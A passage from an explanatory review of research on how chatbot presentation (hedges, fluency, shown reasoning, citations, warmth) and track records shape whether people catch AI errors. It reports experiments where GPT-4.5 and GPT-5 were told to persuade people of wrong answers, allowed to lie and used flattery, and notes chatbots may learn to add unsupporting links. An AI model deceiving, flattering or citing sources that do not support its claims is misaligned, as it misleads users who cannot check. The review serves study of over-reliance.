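| Message and a description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.61 |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 0.98 |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 0.90 |

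With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all. More than half of the improvement came from describing the piece, a fact that participants could compare with the instruction. Hedges on about half of the wrong placements, and on none of the right ones, brought participants to about the level of people who could see the board.

The researchers used the correct answers to place those hedges, so no real system could place them as well. They then tried hedging wherever the model's separately stated probabilities were widely spread. These hedges fell on 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged placements were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements. Acceptance of the 13 right placements fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, participants appeared to do worse with these hedges than with descriptions alone, though the difference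 was not statistically significant.

Participants rated the AI as sounding about equally certain with either set of hedges, at 59 and 57 out of 100, compared with 86 for descriptions alone. They understood both sets of hedges, so the effect depended on where the hedges fell. But the exchanges were recorded, so participants' choices could not change them. In a live task, they might have asked the AI to clarify.

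Marking uncertainty in finer detail doesn't necessarily help people find errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which showing the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting its mistakes. Bo and colleagues had found that highlighting uncertain words made people agree less, so it is unclear whether such marking increases or reduces agreement.

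### What developers ask for and what models do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The early 2025 version lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes it as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, asks Claude to be honest and to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant.

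Models' wording is still a poor guide to their errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 25% of models' wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11% of their right answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. A reader who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would accept three quarters of the errors and would distinguish right from wrong answers with a d′ of about 0.5.

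Some of the questions in that study left out information that the models needed. The models usually answered as if nothing were missing. Only 27 of 471 answers to these questions stated an assumption or pointed out the gap first.

A model that doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one. The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer a question correctly.

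The rate matters a lot to someone who can't check the answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on 60% of the other 40, so it gives 24 wrong answers, and 71% of the answers it gives are right. The second guesses on only 5%, so it gives two wrong answers, and 97% of its answers are right. Users of the second model could safely treat its plain statements as certain, as people tend to do anyway. But a model can also reach a low rate by declining questions it would have got right, so the rate means little without the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.

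## Fluent prose, visible reasoning and cited sources (2023 to 2026)

Besides a level of certainty, a chatbot's answer can have smooth prose, tidy headings, a friendly tone, reasoning steps or links. A reader can check whether a linked page supports the claim and whether each reasoning step follows from the previous one. Style, layout and warmth give a reader nothing to check, because a chatbot can add them to right and wrong answers alike.

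A link can expose an error only if somebody opens it, but even an unopened link may make the answer look more trustworthy.

### Why fluency tells readers less about machine text

People have long had some reason to judge a writer's care by the prose, because writing clearly takes time and is hard to do about something you haven't understood. A muddled report may well come from someone who also rushed the research. Language models produce smooth sentences as easily when they are wrong as when they are right, so their prose isn't evidence of the same care.

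Smooth prose can be much weaker evidence of accuracy in a model's answers than of care in human reports. In an invented example, 80% of careful human reports and 40% of careless ones read smoothly. Smooth prose then has a weight of evidence of ln(0.80 / 0.40), or about 0.7, which doubles the odds that the writer was careful. If 99% of a model's accurate answers and 98% of its inaccurate ones read smoothly, the weight is about 0.01, which barely changes the odds that an answer is accurate. When people use a model to polish their drafts, readers also lose a clue to how careful the writer was.

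In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with machine-learning expertise to judge summaries of research papers. Each summary had three versions: the researchers' original, the same text edited by a small language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Half the readers knew which version they were reading. The others had to guess, and got 35 out of 98 right, about what chance would produce. Of the 33 summaries the model had written, they recognised only 3 and attributed 20 to people.

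| Average trust (−2 to +2) | Written by people | Edited by the model | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who had to guess | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Readers who knew | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues found that 55% of readers who knew which version was which chose the edited summary, while readers who had to guess showed no significant preference. The preference for edited summaries that the paper reports therefore came from the informed readers, who may have liked the idea of a human author with a machine editor more than the resulting prose.

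This experiment gives no evidence that a model's polish alone raises trust. The model also changed what the summaries included, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of polish. It didn't test whether readers noticed mistakes.

### Errors in displayed reasoning

Many chatbots show reasoning steps along with an answer. These steps may not reflect how the model reached the answer, and readers have no way to tell, but they can check whether the steps make sense.

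In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning. They prepared 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture, a short text, a model's reasoning and its verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. In most of them, they planted an error in the reasoning by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "perhaps" in hedged versions and "definitely" in confident ones. Each of 800 people saw one example, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

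| Reasoning | Reported an error | Sensitivity, d′ | Agreement (out of 7) | Trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 0.7 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The d′ values, calculated from the published percentages, measure how well people distinguished each kind of flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Missing steps were the hardest to catch, probably because readers had no written error to spot. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Park and colleagues then examined reasoning from six current models and found that missing steps were also the most common error.

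People who missed a planted error rated their trust at 3.12, nearly as high as for sound reasoning, while those who noticed one rated it at 1.99. Noticing an error therefore seems to lower trust. But everyone answered the question about errors before rating their trust, and people who had just reported an error may have felt obliged to give a low rating. People who disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for errors.

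| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Tone significantly affected how often people reported errors but had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, the percentages for tone appear to include the sound reasoning too. They average 46%, close to the average of all four rows in the first table (48%) and well below the average of the three flawed ones (58%). Some of the drop in reported errors under a confident tone could therefore be fewer false alarms. If so, confident wording made people more lenient but not necessarily worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. The drop was largest for missing steps, though, so people probably did overlook some real errors.

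Seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead people to make less use of their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants first made decisions with the same information as an AI, then got an extra fact that they knew the AI lacked. The extra fact reduced agreement with the AI from 88.7% to 77.3% among those who saw only the AI's answer, and from 90.7% to 81.7% among those who also saw extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect as extensive reasoning. The paper calls the higher agreement increased trust, although agreement measures reliance.

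### Links that people can open

Kim, Liao and Vaughan, who had helped test first-person hedges, later compared explanations with links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an answer contradicted itself.

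The researchers then tested both features on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answers came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both.

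| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Sensitivity, d′ | Response bias, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73% | 32% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. A negative d′ means that people found Theta's wrong answers more convincing than its right ones, which results from choosing questions that mislead most people. Adding links to a bare answer raised d′ by about 0.5 but hardly changed how likely people were to agree overall. Adding an explanation mainly made people more likely to agree, whether Theta was right or wrong.

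The links helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them and 20% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because those who clicked were more careful.

Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. People who saw only a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.92 out of 7, on average. Those who saw a wrong answer with links averaged 5.43, although only 32% of them ended up with the right answer.

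Three of the twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One put Brazil's share of its continent's population at more than two thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People could have caught these errors by reading the explanations, but they still accepted 70% of these wrong answers, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. The comparison is rough because the two sets covered different questions.

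### Citations that do not support the claim

Theta's links led to real and relevant pages, but some AI citations refer to sources that don't exist. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* describes the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether citations raise trust. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Participants gave answers higher trust ratings, and were more willing to share them, when the answers included references. The effect was the same whether the references were valid, broken or invented.

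The text of each answer stayed the same whatever the references were, so a bad reference did not make the answer false. People who trusted an answer just as much with a broken link may still have believed something true, but they credited the answer with support it didn't have.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, got a somewhat different result. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant citations, and others got citations picked at random from answers to other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

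People held the mouse over a citation number to see the web address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. They rated answers 7.55 on average after looking at random citations this way, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is the only direct comparison Ding and colleagues report between random citations and none, and it shows no increase in trust, although they say that even random citations raised it.

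The two experiments' results may differ because it is easy to spot a random citation, such as a link about football under an answer about tax. An invented reference can look right until someone tries to open it.

Some websites let users compare two chatbot answers and vote for the better one. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that users of one such site preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that voters had no significant preference for answers citing better-quality news sources.

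Experts seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025) describes a site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, and reports that they clearly prefer citations that match the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes and found that researchers favoured a wider range of sources but fewer citations in total. In a smaller set of 169 votes, researchers also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

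Votes show which answer people prefer, not whether they would act on it. But developers train chatbots on such preferences. If voters don't open the links, a chatbot can learn to add links whether or not they support the answer.

### Warmth and visual finish

The evidence on warmth is contradictory, even within one research team. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot, either warm or neutral, answered three correctly and three wrongly. People could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

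People relied too much on chatbots even when they could check the answers, and they agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Some checked regardless of the answer, while others never did.

The same researchers then tested warmth on a decision with no correct answer. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for its risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then decided again after an AI assistant argued against the experts. Everyone could get the same arguments, but the warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. Some assistants also explained the arguments in terms of the person's job or hobbies.

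The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal explanations weakened this effect, but adding both restored most or all of it. Neither warmth nor personal explanations had a detectable effect on people's decisions. With every version, most people who had first approved the budget then rejected it.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that when people are uncertain, warmth leads them to accept answers. That doesn't easily explain both results, because nobody had any prior knowledge of the fictional barrier either. Neither experiment tested it, but the praise and emojis may have seemed more out of place to people who had to weigh arguments than to people who only had to accept or reject a fact.

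A chatbot's displayed "thinking" can also mainly convey warmth. Some commercial chatbots show statements such as "I aim to be supportive and non-judgemental", which contain no reasoning for a reader to check. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people seeking help described a chatbot without visible thinking as less warm and less engaging. These impressions don't show whether people would follow the chatbot's advice.

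The closest test of visual presentation is *ReTrace* (2025), which compared a model's reasoning as raw text with two graphical versions, a timeline and a diagram. People correctly judged the answer in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 16 of 18 with the timeline and 17 of 18 with the diagram. The questions were so easy that the graphics could hardly have improved or worsened people's judgments.

None of these experiments changed only the appearance of a chatbot's answer, such as its typography or layout, and measured how often people followed wrong advice. They therefore don't show whether a polished appearance makes errors harder to catch.

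### Checking outside the laboratory

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examines users' behavior in real chatbot conversations that they had shared publicly or agreed to release. Its main analysis covers 368,644 cases in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. A language model classified the replies. In 28.7% of cases, users asked the chatbot for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or disputed its answer ("challenging").

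About 32% of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The real gap is probably smaller, because the software that detected appeals also counted some phrases that weren't, and the records seem to have lost many links. Only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine, contained an address, whereas Kim and colleagues got 5 to 10 sources with each answer when they used it.

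Users scrutinized answers more when they contained a web address. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high as for answers without one, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high. Uncertain wording was much more weakly associated with both (1.10 and 1.04). However, these features were not randomly assigned. Chatbots may give more web addresses when a question is disputed or depends on recent news, and users may question such answers more anyway.

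An answer's features also only weakly predicted how the user would reply (AUC 0.55, where 0.5 is chance). The topic, the purpose of the conversation and how far it had gone predicted replies slightly better (0.59).

Users questioned answers more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, they questioned more than 70% of the answers. Users who had just questioned an answer were about 25 percentage points more likely than other users to question the next one. Most of this difference disappeared when *Signals, Evidence, and Context* compared exchanges within the same conversation. This fits Yazan and colleagues' finding that some people always check and others never do, although the analysis followed conversations rather than people.

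Conversation logs leave out most of what is needed to measure over-reliance. They don't show whether an answer was correct, so a user's challenge to it may be right or mistaken. They also don't record clicks or separate searches, so someone who opened every link, found that the sources supported the answer and moved on would count as having accepted it without visible scrutiny. The analysis also did not measure fluency, formatting or warmth.

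Testing whether these features change how often people check would require varying them at random for real users and recording what they click. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run such experiments on their own services, and think the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

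## Whether experience of the system corrects trust (2019 to 2026)

An operator who works with a system for months can judge it by experience as well as by its display. In experiments, people become more wary of a chatbot that sounds confident but is repeatedly wrong, provided someone tells them when its advice was wrong. Without that feedback, they may keep following an adviser that is wrong every time.

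Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied people running a simulated pasteurization plant whose automatic controllers sometimes failed. Trust fell after a fault and recovered over several trials. A model based on each person's changing trust, confidence in their own manual control and general leaning towards automation explained 61% to 87% of the variation in their use of the controllers. Trust ratings predict use much less well when researchers compare different people at a single moment. Yu, Conway and colleagues, in *User Trust Dynamics*, later found that a system's failures affect trust more than its successes.

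### Claims about accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether a claim about a model's accuracy still affects people's trust after they have seen how well it performs. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some people read that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model answers. After 20 predictions, people learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%, and then made 20 more.

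Before this feedback, people who had read a high figure switched to the model's answer more often. The figure they read explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% afterwards. For rated trust, it explained about 5% of the variation before and 0.8% afterwards. Paying people ten cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

It was reasonable to keep giving the claim some weight. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 80% or less on about 13% of 20-question tests, so the feedback hardly contradicted a claim of 90%. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 predictions. After a perfect score, people still followed the model more if they had read that it was 90% accurate than if they had read 60%. The claim had no detectable effect after a score of 55%, which a model that was really 90%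 accurate would almost never get.

In a third experiment, with 1,042 participants, seeing a higher score led people to follow the model more in the second half and rate it as more trustworthy, whichever claim they had read.

People seem to have compared the model's score with their own. In the first experiment, even those who had read that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it more after learning that it had scored only 80%. Just 3.4% of participants had done as well as the model. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest that people try a task alone before using a model for it, to find out how much help they need.

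### Confidence scores after feedback

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same task but added a confidence score to each of the model's answers. The scores were all between 50% and 80% for about half of the 1,224 participants, and between 80% and 100% for the rest. Each participant also read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate, and learned halfway through that it had been right either 55% or 95% of the time. In the second half, everyone saw the same answers, 80% of which were right.

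The table shows how much each kind of information mattered in that second half. Each figure is the difference, in standard deviations, between people who got the higher value and people who got the lower one.

| | Stated confidence | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that single answers were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Switching to the model's answer | none detected | 0.19 | 0.75 |
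| Rated trust in the model | none detected | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.77 |

A high confidence score made people think an answer was more likely to be right, but did not make them more likely to follow it. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that people's stated beliefs stayed close to the confidence score partly because both used a scale from 0 to 1 and people had just read the score.

The experiment doesn't show that confidence scores become useless with experience. Each person saw only high scores or only low ones, so they had little chance to use the scores to tell good answers from doubtful ones. People working alone were right about 63% of the time in the second half, so most would have done best by almost always following the model, whatever its confidence.

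Experience also misled some people. Those who had seen the model score 55% followed it less in the second half, when it was right 80% of the time. Both papers warn that people may put too much weight on a few results.

Even one revealed result can outweigh a display, as it did in Warren and colleagues' experiment with screenshots of chatbot answers.

### Advisers that are always wrong

In all these experiments, the researchers told people how well the system had done. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested people without giving them this information.

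Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how often participants gave in.

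The AI advisers were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both since superseded. The researchers instructed them to persuade people of an assigned answer and allowed them to lie, so these advisers may have been harder to resist than an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake. Most participants were students, including everyone in the first three experiments.

People learned the right answer after every conversation in the first experiment but never learned it in the second. They had been very unsure about the last question.

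| Adviser's record so far | Gave in, with feedback (123 people) | Gave in, without feedback (128 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The adviser's record made a difference only when people received feedback. Even then, 61% changed their answers to match an adviser that they knew had been wrong four times in a row. About 40% might have changed their answers anyway because they were so unsure. But when there are only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong gives people a good reason to choose the answer it didn't recommend. People rated their likelihood of following this adviser in real life at an average of only 2.5 out of 7.

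In a stricter third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or none. The last conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who gave in replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Some students had conversations, while others saw only a one-line hint stating what "the correct answer" was.

| | Gave in after an always-right record | Gave in after an always-wrong record |
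|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The records mattered only when students got feedback. Without feedback, students gave in more often to the adviser that had always been wrong (48% versus 38%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Feedback did not help students recognise the false claim. Those who had learned that their adviser was always right gave up a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% of students who had an equally good adviser but got no feedback. Knowing an adviser's record affects how readily people agree with it in general, which helps if the next piece of advice is as good as the earlier ones but can mislead them if it is worse. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than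 gained, but the difference between the feedback and no-feedback groups is too large to put down to chance and suggests that a confirmed good record can also increase reliance.

Feedback did not remove the effect of presentation either. With the same record, a conversation was always more persuasive than a hint. But a conversation also contains arguments and replies to objections, so the two differ in more than style.

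Students without feedback had some reason to be suspicious. During the first four conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones, a sensitivity of about 0.9. With hints, they accepted 25% of the true claims and 32% of the false ones. Arguing with the adviser therefore seems to have exposed some of its errors, although the true and false claims came from advisers with different records, so part of the gap may reflect growing trust in the good one. But students who had resisted false claims were no more sceptical of the adviser in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

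### Human advisers and flattery

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 decision-makers were adults recruited online, and all got feedback. Across all conversations, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The gap was there from the start, before either kind of adviser had a track record.

A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, 55% of people gave in to an AI that had been right half the time, and 90% gave in to one that had always been right. For human advisers, the figures were 45% and 51%. *The dynamics of trust*, an earlier comparison, likewise found that the link between people's trust and the tasks they handed over was weaker with a human partner than with a machine.

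The human advisers were other participants, with no special knowledge of the questions. In about half the conversations, they had to argue against their own answer. Their median message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would follow a chatbot more readily than a human expert.

Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations. When the AI disagreed with someone and its first message contained flattery, the odds that the person would give in were 2.49 times as high as without flattery. If half of people gave in without flattery, about 71% would give in with it. But the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may have appeared more often with people who were already easy to persuade. Flattery also wasn't essential, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though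 it flattered people in only 8% of conversations on comparable questions, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

### How many results an operator needs

A few results are enough to tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong. Real aids are more alike. Suppose an operator wants to know whether an aid is 95% or 80% reliable, and at first considers both equally likely. A right answer is slightly more likely from the better aid, so each one multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. A wrong answer is four times as likely from the worse aid, so each one divides the odds by four:

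odds that the aid is the better one = 1.19^(right answers) × 0.25^(wrong answers)

| Results seen | Probability that the aid is the 95% one |
|---|---|
| 5 right | 70% |
| 10 right | 85% |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 54% |
| 18 right | 96% |
| 19 right, 1 wrong | 87% |

One error cancels about eight successes. So when failures affect trust more than successes, as Yu and colleagues found, people are not necessarily overreacting.

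The operator needs to see about 50 results to tell the two aids apart with less than a 5% chance of being wrong either way. Five or fewer errors in those results would point to the better aid.

Presentation can affect an operator's initial trust. Suppose a polished display leads one operator to think an aid is four times as likely to be the better of two as the worse, while a crude display leads another to think the worse is four times as likely. After both see the same five right answers, the first is 90% sure that the aid is the better one, and the second is 37% sure. If they go on to see 50 results, 10 of them wrong, both will put the probability below 1%, and the initial display will hardly matter.

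Few operators get 50 clear results quickly. If they learn the outcome of only one case in ten, they need 500 cases to get 50 results. If outcomes are disputed and one report in ten is wrong, they need about 120 results instead of 50. When outcomes take months to arrive, the developer may replace the software before then, and the old version's record may not apply to the new one.

### Cockpits, clinics and offices

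Pilots often see the effect of an action within seconds. But dangerous events are rare, so a pilot may get very few chances to judge the aid that warns of them. Pilots who obey a collision warning also usually can't know what would have happened if they had ignored it. Simulators can provide many more chances to judge the aid, but they teach pilots the right level of trust only if the simulated aid fails about as often as the real one, and in similar ways.

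In medicine, the software's advice can determine which results doctors see. A doctor who biopsies a mole learns from the laboratory whether it is cancer, but one who follows advice to leave a mole alone may hear nothing more unless it is cancer and the patient comes back. Doctors therefore see the software's false alarms but few of its misses, and could wrongly conclude that it is too cautious. Clinics could correct this by following up a random sample of patients, including those for whom the software advised doing nothing, and showing doctors the results.

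Few studies have examined how people adjust after errors in risky decisions like these. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and found only one that deliberately exposed people to an AI's errors. In that study, people's reliance on the AI fell less than their rated trust in it.

Office work varies more in how easily users can discover errors. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code may soon see whether it fails. Someone who asks for a summary of a long report can discover an omission only by reading the report, which the summary was meant to avoid. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. The results of financial or career advice may come much later, and a job application may fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. Questions about how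 to deal with other people may never have a clear answer.

Users can get some feedback by asking a chatbot questions whose answers they already know. But a chatbot may do better on those questions than on the ones they can't check.
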